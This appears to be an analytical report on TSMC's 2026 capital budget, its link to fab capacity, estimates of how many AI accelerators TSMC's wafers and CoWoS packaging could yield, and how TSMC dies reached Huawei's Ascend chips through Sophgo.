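On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up from first production to full output. The second Arizona fab shows how much of that time goes on machines. Builders had finished it by January 2026, but volume production is not due until the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later. TSMC planned to install equipment during 2026. Once volume production starts, each wafer still takes three to four months to process.

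Wei told analysts in January that the 2026 budget would add "almost none" to output that year and a little in 2027, and that TSMC was spending for supply in 2028 and 2029 (TSMC). That delay applies to new fabs. A machine installed in a finished building can produce wafers much sooner, and TSMC was equipping several 2 nm buildings in 2026. TSMC doesn't publish how the budget is split between machines and construction, so outsiders can't tell how much of it will add output early.

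### The 2026 budget

| Call | Budget for 2026 | Spending in the quarter just ended |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | $11.5 billion |
| April | Towards the high end of $52–56 billion | $11.1 billion |
| July | $60–64 billion | $15.7 billion |
| October | $60–64 billion | $13.8 billion |

The midpoint of TSMC's capital spending guidance rose from $54 billion to $62 billion, or 15%, in six months. The July increase surprised analysts, who had expected $53.6 billion on average (S&P Global, 2026), even though TSMC had pointed towards $56 billion in April. Wei attributed the increase to higher demand and higher prices for machines (LSEG). He didn't say how much each contributed, so an unknown part of the extra $8 billion will cover higher prices rather than add capacity.

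TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach its budget, it must spend $19.4–23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 24% more than in the second quarter, when its spending was the highest of the year so far. Its target was much easier a year earlier. In October 2025 it narrowed that year's budget to $40–42 billion, according to Futu (2025), which left $10.6–12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, and it spent $11.5 billion.

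TSMC could therefore spend less than its 2026 budget. Huang described equipment supply as tight in October (张's transcript), and a machine that arrives in January instead of December can move its cost into the next year. A shortfall of a few billion dollars would delay some capacity but would be weak evidence of lower demand. Spending in a single quarter is even less informative, since it fell 12% from the second quarter to the third while TSMC was trying to speed up construction.

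### Where the money goes

In July TSMC gave the following split, which it did not repeat in October. The amounts apply the percentages to the $60–64 billion budget.

| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $42–51.2 billion |
| Specialty technologies | About 10% | $6–6.4 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10–20% | $6–12.8 billion |

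Specialty technologies are mostly older processes adapted for products such as image sensors and car chips. The last row matters most for counting accelerators because it includes CoWoS packaging. However, the top of its range is more than twice the bottom, and the row also covers spending on things other than packaging.

The range is too wide to show whether this spending rose. TSMC gave the same 10–20% for 2025, according to Webull, which works out at $4.1 to 8.2 billion. Spending in this category could have tripled in 2026 or fallen by a quarter. A fall seems unlikely because TSMC was adding packaging lines so quickly, but that evidence comes from outside the budget. The increase since 2022 is clearer. TSMC allocated 10% of about $36 billion that year, or $3.6 billion, to packaging and mask making (AllMind's *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022)). Even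 the lowest figure for 2026 is well above that, though the category now also covers testing and "others".

On the July call, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the 10–20% went to packaging alone, and suggested that TSMC list it separately. Wei replied that TSMC could not be specific about how much each area would get. He said it buys whichever machines are the bottleneck at the time, so it needs to be able to move money between the front end (making wafers) and the back end (packaging and testing). Testers, for example, had recently run short because some customers' products needed more testing (LSEG).

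That is a fair reason not to promise a packaging budget in advance, but it hardly justifies withholding the figure afterwards, since TSMC must know by January how much it spent on packaging the year before. TSMC may keep the figure combined because a separate one would help customers and competitors estimate CoWoS capacity, but Wei didn't say so.

### Why spending does not convert cleanly into capacity

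The cost of capacity rises with each new node. Huang said in January that equipping a fab to make 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and that A14, the generation due in 2028, will cost still more (TSMC). He also listed inflation and the cost of building abroad but quantified neither.

These effects can absorb most of an increase in the budget. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 guidance is 52% above the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that machine prices rose 5% and the shift towards 2 nm made the average unit of capacity another 25% more expensive. The 2026 budget would then buy only about 15% more capacity than the 2025 budget did.

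Timing also makes it harder to convert spending into capacity. TSMC bought a second large site in Arizona, which will produce nothing until the company builds there. Wei also said in April that TSMC was building clean rooms and buying machines earlier than it had planned. If TSMC pays in 2026 for a machine it had planned to buy in 2027, the 2026 budget rises and the capacity arrives sooner, but the eventual total capacity doesn't change.

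Some new capacity hardly appears in the capital budget. TSMC gets more wafers from existing fabs by raising productivity and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It is relying mainly on these methods for extra output in 2026 and 2027, the years accelerator buyers most want to know about. In January, Wei mentioned productivity gains of 1% or 2% from using AI in the fabs, which he described as free.

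Depreciation is a better guide than capital spending to when capacity comes into use. Companies spread the cost of a machine over several years, starting when it is ready for use, so depreciation leaves out empty buildings and machines still in crates. TSMC expected depreciation to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of 2 nm, while its capital budget grew by about half. But depreciation also leaves out old machines that still make wafers after TSMC has written off their full cost.

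### Growth rates and opening dates

TSMC sometimes describes capacity directly. At its May 2026 symposium, it said that 2 nm capacity would grow by 70% a year through 2028, with five fabs ramping up in 2026 (Taipei Times). Counting from 2026, capacity would be 2.9 times as large by 2028. Yu said in July that TSMC had also shown combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about threefold, at the symposium. She asked whether both rates still held, and Wei answered only "now is bigger".

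In October he added that annual capacity for the 2 nm family would more than double in 2027 (张). Much of that increase could come from machines already in place by the end of 2026. If monthly capacity rose steadily from almost nothing in January 2026 to 100 units in December, capacity for the year would be about 600 units. With no new machines, TSMC would still have 1,200 units in 2027, twice as much. The real ramp started from a little above zero, so TSMC needs some new machines to more than double annual capacity, but far fewer than the headline suggests.

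The 25% rate is a five-year average, so it is a poor guide to any single year. Epoch AI's count of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose by roughly half in 2025, probably in part because TSMC used its existing fabs more fully. As with CoWoS, TSMC gives no starting level for either node group.

For individual fabs, TSMC gives dates. The table shows when it expected volume production to start at its new 3 nm fabs.

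| Fab | Date given in April 2026 | Date given in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | Not announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

Both Tainan fabs are due less than two years after TSMC announced them, and the first could start in under 14 months. That is much faster than Wei's two to three years, so TSMC had probably begun work on the sites or the buildings before the announcements. In Japan, TSMC had started construction by January but said that the choice of technology would depend on customers. By April it had settled on 3 nm. TSMC can therefore spend money on a building before outsiders, and possibly TSMC itself, know what the building will make.

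These dates mark the start of production, when output is small. Two quarters after TSMC began volume production at 2 nm, the node brought in only 3% of wafer revenue. A new 3 nm fab should ramp up faster, because TSMC already knows the process well. But if the first Tainan fab starts in March 2027, its first accelerators would not be ready until about July to September, and most of its contribution would come in 2028 or later. TSMC hasn't published how many wafers a month any of the four fabs will make.

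Counts of fabs under construction are no substitute for spending guidance as a forecast of capacity. In 張's transcript of the October call, Wei says that nearly 20 were under construction worldwide, but the summary above the transcript and SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) both give the number as nearly 25. The lower figure fits better with the 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad that Wei listed next, but those include packaging plants, and he didn't give their sizes. Wei expected the extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged for Arizona in July to pay for four or more additional fabs, but he declined to give a schedule.

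### How well past plans predicted output

TSMC made its last multi-year spending forecast during the 2021 chip shortage. It planned to invest about $100 billion over three years in capacity and research (Taipei Times' *TSMC announces US$100bn plan for R&D and expansion* (2021)). After the April earnings call that year, SemiWiki (2021) reported that most of the money was capital spending, with $30 billion in 2021 and the rest in 2022 and 2023. It also predicted that TSMC would exceed the total.

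TSMC's capital spending from 2021 to 2023 came very close to $100 billion. The company put its total for 2021 to 2025 at $167 billion, and subtracting the last two years leaves about $96 billion. Including research spending would take the three-year total past $100 billion.

The plan was much less accurate for individual years. TSMC budgeted $40–44 billion for 2022, then said in July that spending would be near the bottom of that range because some machines were late (TelecomLead's *TSMC to cut Capex for 2022 to around $36 billion* (2022)). In October it cut the figure to about $36 billion, 14% below the midpoint of the original range. Huang attributed half of that cut to late machines and half to a weaker outlook for demand.

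Wei warned that month that the chip industry would probably shrink in 2023, but expected TSMC to grow (Taipei Times' *TSMC cuts capital spending 18 percent* (2022)). Its revenue instead fell by about 9% in US dollars. An outsider who read the 2021 plan as a forecast of chip output would have expected a strong 2023, but customers bought less even though TSMC had spent the money.

| Year | Capital spending | Net revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
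|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $36 billion | $76 billion | 47% |
| 2023 | About $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) | About $176 billion (forecast) | 34–36% |

Spending was just as poor a guide to growth. It stayed near $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, yet revenue rose 76% between 2023 and 2025, as TSMC filled idle capacity and sold more expensive wafers. Because spending takes two to three years to add capacity, those two flat years may be part of the reason supply was so tight in 2026.

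Since 2024 TSMC has spent about a third of its revenue on capital projects, and Huang said in April that he did not expect a sudden surge in that share. The budget therefore partly reflects current sales. On its July call, for example, TSMC raised its capital budget and also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from above 30% to slightly above 40%. These two increases partly overlap as evidence of future AI chip supply.

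A fab's planned node can change as well as the year. In October 2022, TechPowerUp (2022) reported that demand had weakened for 7 nm chips, which were meant to be a key part of TSMC's new fab in Kaohsiung. TSMC now makes 2 nm wafers in Kaohsiung. A forecast of 7 nm capacity based on the original plan would have been wrong and would have missed a site that became important for 2 nm.

TSMC has not repeated the 2021 exercise. Analysts asked for a three-year figure in January, April and July, but Huang said only that spending in the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the past three. That minimum is very low. For 2027 alone, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Even at $75 billion, TSMC would spend about $137 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, exceeding $101 billion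 before the third year begins.

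## How closely the figures fix the number of AI chips

Turning a count of logic wafers into a count of accelerators takes four more numbers. TSMC has published only one of them, a packaging yield. The calculation is:

accelerators = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

Nvidia's B200 is a useful example because it has two large logic dies, of about 800 mm² each.

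1. A 300 mm wafer that loses 3 mm around its edge has a usable area of about 67,900 mm². That would be enough for almost 85 dies if none of it went to waste, but only about 62 whole ones fit.
2. The two dies in a B200 cost about $900 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At $17,500 to $18,500 per wafer, that means 39 to 41 good dies per wafer, a yield of about 65%.
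3. Forty good dies make 20 pairs.
4. If 95% of packages work, one wafer yields 19 B200s.

Epoch AI calculated the $900 from an assumed yield, so the 65% in the second step only recovers that assumption. Epoch AI gives a yield range of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes, with large dies towards the bottom. A 50% yield gives 15 B200s per wafer, and an 85% yield gives 25.

The packaging yield was probably lower when Blackwell was new. Epoch AI estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200 (range $420 to $1,700). A failed package wastes about $3,800 of dies and memory, so $1,000 implies roughly one failure for every four successes, or a yield near 80%. At that yield, a wafer produces 16 B200s. TSMC's figure of 98% dates from May 2026, after the process had improved.

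Newer chips may need many more wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that if TSMC gave AI a quarter of its 437,000 smartphone wafers at 3 nm, it could make about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. That is only 6.4 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure is a third of the B200's, possibly because the wafers also have to supply the 3 nm CPUs and network chips that Nvidia sells alongside the GPUs.

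### What half a percentage point is worth

The half-point rounding error in TSMC's 3 nm share for the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to about 9,900 wafers. That is enough for 188,000 accelerators at 19 per wafer, or 63,000 at Rubin's 6.4 per wafer. For comparison, Nvidia sold about 888,000 B200s and B300s in the third quarter of 2025.

The effect of a half-point error depends on the method. An analyst who assumes that a fixed fraction of 3 nm wafers becomes accelerators will be wrong by only 1.5%, because the error is half a point out of 33. An analyst who subtracts estimated phone and PC wafers from the total and counts the remainder as AI puts the whole error into the accelerator count.

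The assumed wafer price affects the count far more. At 19 accelerators per wafer, raising the assumed price of a 3 nm wafer from $20,000 to $22,000 lowers the count by 1.1 million accelerators.

### The two ceilings in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 10% of leading-edge logic wafers and 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. The table converts both amounts into a number of B200-sized accelerators.

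| | Logic wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in 2025 | 3.83 million | 645,000 |
| Used by the four designers | 383,000 (10%) | 561,000 (87%) |
| B200s per wafer | 19 | 15.2 |
| Ceiling, if every wafer went to B200s | 73 million | 9.8 million |
| The four designers' use, in B200s | 7.3 million | 8.5 million |
| Ceiling divided by use | 10 | 1.15 |

The wafer count alone is enough to rule out 80 million accelerators, but not 30 million. The CoWoS ceiling is only 15% above the four designers' use, so it can almost serve as an estimate. The ceiling based on TSMC's own accounts is looser.

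The logic column uses world supply because Epoch AI's cost figures fit that total better, although Epoch AI describes the 10% as a share of TSMC's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic, which is $18,300 per wafer if they used 383,000 wafers. If they had used a tenth of TSMC's 3.45 million wafers, each wafer would have cost $20,300, more than Epoch AI assumes for either node. The 383,000 wafers are about 11% of TSMC's output.

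#### How Epoch AI built the estimate

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses sales to estimate the number of AI chips. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides AI revenue by estimated prices per chip. For Google, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and for Amazon it relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed. Most of the resulting 90% ranges span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

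It then moves each chip's inputs back to when the designer used them. With lags of ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging, it assigns about 77% of a quarter's logic use and two-thirds of its CoWoS use to the previous quarter. Next it adds chips that designers had made but not sold, and converts the total into wafers using die sizes and yields.

Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that holds 90% of the results shows the uncertainty from the inputs. That range doesn't account for a mistake shared by every run, such as leaving out a chip designer.

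Nvidia has provided one real test of the sales figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is 2% too low, but its Blackwell count is 15% too low. Because a Blackwell has two logic dies and a Hopper has one, the error in total dies is larger, with the model's 9.4 million falling 6% below the 10 million implied by Nvidia's figures.

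Other analysts' CoWoS figures are also close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated AMD's 2025 use at 52,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. It estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, though Broadcom also makes chips for other companies. This agreement is weaker evidence than Nvidia's disclosure because the analysts may rely on the same suppliers and rumours.

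#### The earlier figure of 12%

An earlier version of the Epoch AI study found that the four designers used about 12% of logic wafers and over 90% of CoWoS capacity. It assumed a 16-week lag for logic, so it compared chips sold in 2025 with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Taking 12% of the midpoint gives about 400,000 wafers, which is close to the later version's figure of about 383,000 out of a larger supply.

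The lag is still unsettled, since Epoch AI's FAQ gives 12 weeks for logic, not ten. Because supply is growing this quickly, a few weeks' difference in the lag can change the percentage by a point or two without changing the number of chips.

#### Memory as a third ceiling

By late 2025, memory probably limited output more than packaging did. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83% to 86% in each later quarter. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value, rose to 92% in the third quarter and 97% in the fourth.

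None of TSMC's figures would have shown this, because TSMC doesn't make the memory. The fourth-quarter HBM figure is less certain than most, because it depends on when Nvidia bought the memory it held at the end of the year.

### Whether 3 nm wafers became the tighter limit in 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that 3 nm wafers had become the main bottleneck and that the CoWoS shortage was easing. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 were moving to 3 nm, where they competed with phone and PC processors. They expected AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting CPUs and networking chips as well as accelerators.

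A month later, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described both as in short supply. TrendForce expected the packaging shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027.

Wei's July remark that packaging was limiting customers' growth is more recent than either, so packaging very likely still mattered in mid-2026. But Chiam and colleagues also argue that TSMC plans CoWoS around its 3 nm supply, because it has no reason to build packaging lines for dies it can't make. That could reconcile these accounts, since the two limits would stay close together and either could be the tighter one in a given quarter.

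This makes TSMC's published figures more useful than they were in 2025. If AI takes 60% of 3 nm wafers, the 3 nm ceiling is only 1.7 times AI's use. At 86%, it would be 1.16 times, about as close as the CoWoS ceiling was in 2025. An analyst could then use TSMC's published 3 nm revenue, rather than its unpublished packaging capacity, to set a fairly tight limit on new AI chips.

That limit would still exclude some accelerators. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell, which is made on a 5 nm-family process, to outsell Rubin in 2026, and AMD's MI400 uses 2 nm compute dies. The percentages are also forecasts from a private model, and TSMC publishes nothing that could confirm them.

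The CoWoS estimates suggest that many of the 3 nm wafers sold for AI do not become accelerators at the B200's rate of 19 per wafer. If each wafer sold for $20,000, TSMC sold about 1.55 million 3 nm wafers in the first nine months of 2026. If 60% of them went to AI, those 930,000 wafers would have been enough for almost 18 million accelerators at that rate. TSMC's CoWoS lines could have packaged only 11 to 13 million accelerators of the B200's size in the same months, and some of that capacity went to Blackwell. AI's share may have been below 60% early in the year. Otherwise, a large part of those wafers must have become CPUs and network chips, or each new accelerator must need far more silicon than a B200.

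### Checking against TSMC's own AI revenue

A high-teens share of TSMC's $122.4 billion revenue in 2025 puts AI accelerator revenue at $20.8 to 23.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates the four designers' costs at $15.3 billion, with $7.0 billion for logic and $8.3 billion for CoWoS. That is only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the accelerator revenue, which leaves $5.5 to 8 billion unaccounted for.

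Extra chips can't explain most of this. At the same cost per chip, TSMC would have had to make 36% to 52% more accelerators than Epoch AI counted, but its CoWoS lines could have packaged only about 15% more. If other firms had packaged the rest, TSMC would have earned nothing from that packaging.

Packaging revenue can't explain all of it either. TSMC said advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $12.2 to 12.9 billion. Even if all of that came from AI accelerators, it would exceed Epoch AI's CoWoS figure by at most $4.6 billion. Some of it came from other products, so packaging explains less than that.

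The table gives a generous estimate for each explanation. The amounts are rough, and several of them rest on guesses.

| Explanation | Effect on the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Epoch AI missed | Up to $2.3 billion | All unused CoWoS capacity went to AI chips at the same cost |
| Higher CoWoS prices | Up to $1.7 billion | Prices 20% above Epoch AI's |
| Testing and mask making | Up to $1.1 billion | AI's share of other non-wafer revenue |
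| Higher logic wafer prices | Up to $1.0 billion | $20,000 per wafer, not $17,500 |
| HBM base dies | Up to $0.7 billion | 2% of the $35 billion HBM market |
| Timing | Widens it by about $0.3 billion | TSMC books packaging about a month after it starts |

Some of the missed chips come from designers that the study does not track, which Epoch AI says include Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. Others are Blackwells that the sales model seems to have undercounted. If the model missed 460,000 of these GPUs, at about $2,000 each for logic and packaging, they would account for $0.9 billion of the $2.3 billion.

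Prices are a likely cause of the gap because Epoch AI had to estimate them, but they could not explain all of it. Even the smallest gap would require a 5 nm wafer to cost about $24,000, well above Epoch AI's high estimate of $19,000. Base dies, the logic dies at the bottom of HBM stacks, probably contributed little in 2025 because memory companies mostly made their own for the HBM generation then in use.

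Timing makes the discrepancy slightly worse. Epoch AI counts CoWoS capacity when a chip enters the packaging line, but TSMC earns the revenue when it finishes packaging the chip. In a year of growth, more chips enter the line than leave it, so Epoch AI's figure should be a little higher than TSMC's revenue from the same chips.

The rows add up to $6.5 billion, enough to explain a gap in the lower half of the range. But the explanations are unlikely to all be near their maximum at once, so AI's share was probably closer to 17% than 19%, or Epoch AI's prices are further off than the table allows. The check supports the order of magnitude of Epoch AI's chip count and would have exposed an error of a factor of two or three, but it is too imprecise to show whether the count is 10% too low.

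### Chips that designers had not sold

A count based on designers' sales misses chips that are still in a warehouse, although TSMC's revenue includes them. Many chips were in warehouses in 2025.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. The H200 is a later version of Hopper, and Nvidia probably intended to sell these to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. Nvidia also wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s, a weaker Hopper made for China, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing the write-down by the estimated production cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

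Together these are 1.3 to 1.4 million GPUs that TSMC had made and Nvidia had not sold. Each GPU has one large die, and a wafer yields about 39 dies, so the stock used roughly 35,000 logic wafers. That is less than 2% of TSMC's 5 nm output for 2025 but about 9% of what the four designers used. An analyst who estimated AI wafers from Nvidia's sales alone would miss these wafers, so Epoch AI adds them back.

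Unsold chips can distort later years too. TSMC made most of the H200s in 2025, so if Nvidia sells them in 2026, a count based on sales would be too high for 2026, after being too low for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia completed 45% of the H200 stock in the third quarter of 2025 and most of the H20s between January and April, but it guessed both schedules from sales patterns.

Most stock is not stranded in this way. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished products. Subtracting $2.45 billion for the H200s from the finished products leaves enough for up to a million B200s at their production cost. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold most of these within about a quarter. It also estimates that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached the packaging stage, so they had used CoWoS capacity and memory as well as wafers.

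No comparable figure exists for Google and Amazon because their suppliers hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI instead projects their early 2026 sales and says this probably understates their use.

TSMC tries to avoid making chips that end up in storage. Wei said in July that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the building and the racks (LSEG's transcript), and in October that it had sent its own teams to inspect sites in the United States (张's transcript). Such checks could reveal a late building or a missing power supply, but they would not have helped with the H20s and H200s, which Nvidia couldn't sell because of export rules.

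### The combined error

The table lists the main unknowns in each method and how much each unknown could change the estimated number of B200-sized accelerators. The ranges are for 2025, except in the first two rows.

| Unknown | Plausible range | Effect on the count | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From logic wafers** | | | |
| 3 nm share on results day, third quarter of 2026 | 32.5–33.5% | ±1.5% | TSMC, exact in the later accounts |
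| Price of a 3 nm wafer | $17,000–22,000 | −9% to +18% | Outside estimates |
| Die yield | 50–85% | −23% to +31% | Outside estimates |
| AI's share of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 10–12% | Up to +20% | Outside estimates based on chip sales |
| **From packaging** | | | |
| CoWoS capacity for the year | 600,000–690,000 wafers | ±7% | Analysts' reports |
| B200 packages per wafer | 15–17 | ±6% | Geometry |
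| Share of capacity in use | 80–100% | ±11% | Outside estimates |
| Packaging yield | 80–98% | −16% to +3% | TSMC for 2026, outside estimates for 2025 |
| **From AI revenue** | | | |
| AI's share of TSMC's revenue | 17–19% | ±6% | TSMC, in words |
| TSMC's revenue per B200 | $2,000–2,500 | −10% to +13% | Outside estimates |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The estimate for 2025 is then about 5 to 10 million B200-sized accelerators based on logic wafers, and about 7 to 10 million based on packaging. AI revenue gives about 8 to 12 million, which is probably too high because that revenue also covers work such as testing, and because more than 10 million would be hard to fit within the limit set by CoWoS capacity.

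The 10% share used in the logic result comes from the same sales estimates as Epoch AI's count, so the result is not an independent check on that count. Without that share, TSMC's wafer revenue gives only the upper limit of tens of millions. The packaging and revenue methods don't rely on chip sales, and their ranges overlap between about 8 and 10 million. The actual number of accelerators was probably higher, since many of the chips made in 2025 were smaller than a B200.

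TSMC's figures alone show that AI accelerators brought in roughly $21 to 23 billion in 2025, and that advanced packaging brought in no more than about $13 billion. To convert those amounts into a number of chips, an analyst needs an outside estimate of TSMC's revenue per chip.

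## Customers TSMC does not name, and the dies made for Huawei

An estimate of how many AI chips TSMC made does not show who ended up with them. The two kinds of figures TSMC publishes about its buyers are revenue from its largest customers, without their names, and revenue by the country where customers are headquartered. Neither shows where a chip went after it reached the company that ordered it.

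### The largest customers

Accounting rules require a company to report its revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, but let it withhold the customer's name. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* list two such customers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | NT$352.3 billion (12%) | NT$727.0 billion (19%) | +106% |
| Customer B | NT$624.3 billion (22%) | NT$645.2 billion (17%) | +3% |
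| Net revenue | NT$2,894.3 billion | NT$3,809.1 billion | +32% |

Analysts take Customer A to be Nvidia, mainly because Jensen Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer (a Taiwan News report reposted on SemiWiki). They take Customer B to be Apple because it was the largest customer before that. The growth rates fit these identifications, since Customer A's purchases doubled in a year when TSMC's HPC revenue grew 48%, and Customer B's barely rose in a year when smartphone revenue grew 11%. TSMC hasn't confirmed either name, but very few other companies could spend $20 billion a year on chips.

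At the year's average exchange rate, Customer A spent about $23.4 billion in 2025, as much as TSMC earned from all AI accelerators that year, going by their "high-teens" share of its revenue. Some of that accelerator revenue came from Google, AMD and Amazon, so Nvidia must have spent several billion dollars on other products, such as gaming chips, CPUs and networking chips. If two-thirds of the accelerator revenue came from Nvidia, these other products cost it $8 to 9.5 billion. Customer A's total is therefore a fairly loose upper limit on what Nvidia paid TSMC for accelerators.

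TSMC thus almost reveals Nvidia's total spending once a year. This makes it less likely that TSMC withholds a GPU figure to keep that total secret, although a GPU figure would also show how Nvidia divides its spending.

No third customer reached the 10% threshold in 2025, so AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom each spent less than $12.2 billion. The ten largest customers together provided 78% of revenue, up from 70% in 2023, according to TSMC's annual report. The eight besides Customers A and B spent about $6.4 billion each on average, and the remaining 524 customers spent about $50 million each.

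### Revenue by headquarters

| Customers' headquarters | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NT$1,992.3 billion | NT$2,834.7 billion | 74.4% |
| China | NT$331.7 billion | NT$327.5 billion | 8.6% |
| Taiwan | NT$270.4 billion | NT$299.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Japan | NT$144.2 billion | NT$150.4 billion | 3.9% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | NT$102.8 billion | NT$126.6 billion | 3.3% |
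| Others | NT$52.9 billion | NT$70.4 billion | 1.8% |

This table gives little information about where chips end up. Nvidia has its headquarters in California, so TSMC counts revenue from an Nvidia GPU as American even if a server maker in Taiwan installs it and a data centre in Malaysia runs it. TSMC would have counted even revenue from the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, under the United States.

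The China row has errors in both directions, because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies buy from foreign designers and includes chips that they put into phones and sell abroad. It would also leave out orders that a Chinese buyer placed through a company based elsewhere. In early 2025 TSMC stopped supplying PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Any sales to PowerAIR would have appeared outside the China row, wherever the chips went.

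### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend AI accelerators, provides the best test of what these figures can miss. In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to foreign foundries, which effectively stopped them from making Huawei's chips. TSMC says it ended all shipments to Huawei in mid-September of that year (Taiwan News).

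Two years later Huawei began selling a new accelerator, the Ascend 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as made in mainland China and pointed to Huawei's close work with SMIC, a Chinese foundry. In autumn 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a die made by TSMC (Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025)).

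Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (South China Morning Post). Reuters' sources also said that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC (TechSpot). Sophgo denied any connection and said it had given TSMC evidence of this (heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*).

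The evidence that TSMC made the dies is much stronger than the public evidence about how Huawei got them. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). TSMC did not dispute this, but said the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling that die (Notebookcheck). The public evidence that Huawei got the dies through Sophgo consists of anonymous sources and TSMC's decision to cut Sophgo off.

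In its first public statement, on 18 October 2024, TSMC said only that it obeyed the law and would act promptly on any sign of a problem (Taipei Times (2024)). The annual report adds that in the same month TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted entity might have obtained one type of chip made for a customer, but the report names neither the entity nor the customer.

TSMC also argues in the annual report that a foundry knows little about what happens to chips after it sells them, and may be unable to check the features that export rules depend on. This is partly fair, because a design file doesn't identify its original author. But Tom's Hardware notes that this design had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. Such a chip is very expensive to develop, so TSMC could have asked who was paying for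 it.

#### How many dies

Neither TSMC nor the US government has published a count of the dies made for Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials put the number at more than 2 million (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Reuters reported nearly 3 million (TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*).

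Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei. They calculated that this was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B chips, which use one die each, and 1.05 million Ascend 910C chips, which use two.

These estimates are compatible because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. The two higher estimates may share a source, so their agreement only weakly supports 2.9 million.

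### The US investigation

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips at 7 nm or below to China if customers could use them for AI. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to its trade blacklist. That April, Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. For comparison, Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei (Claims Journal).

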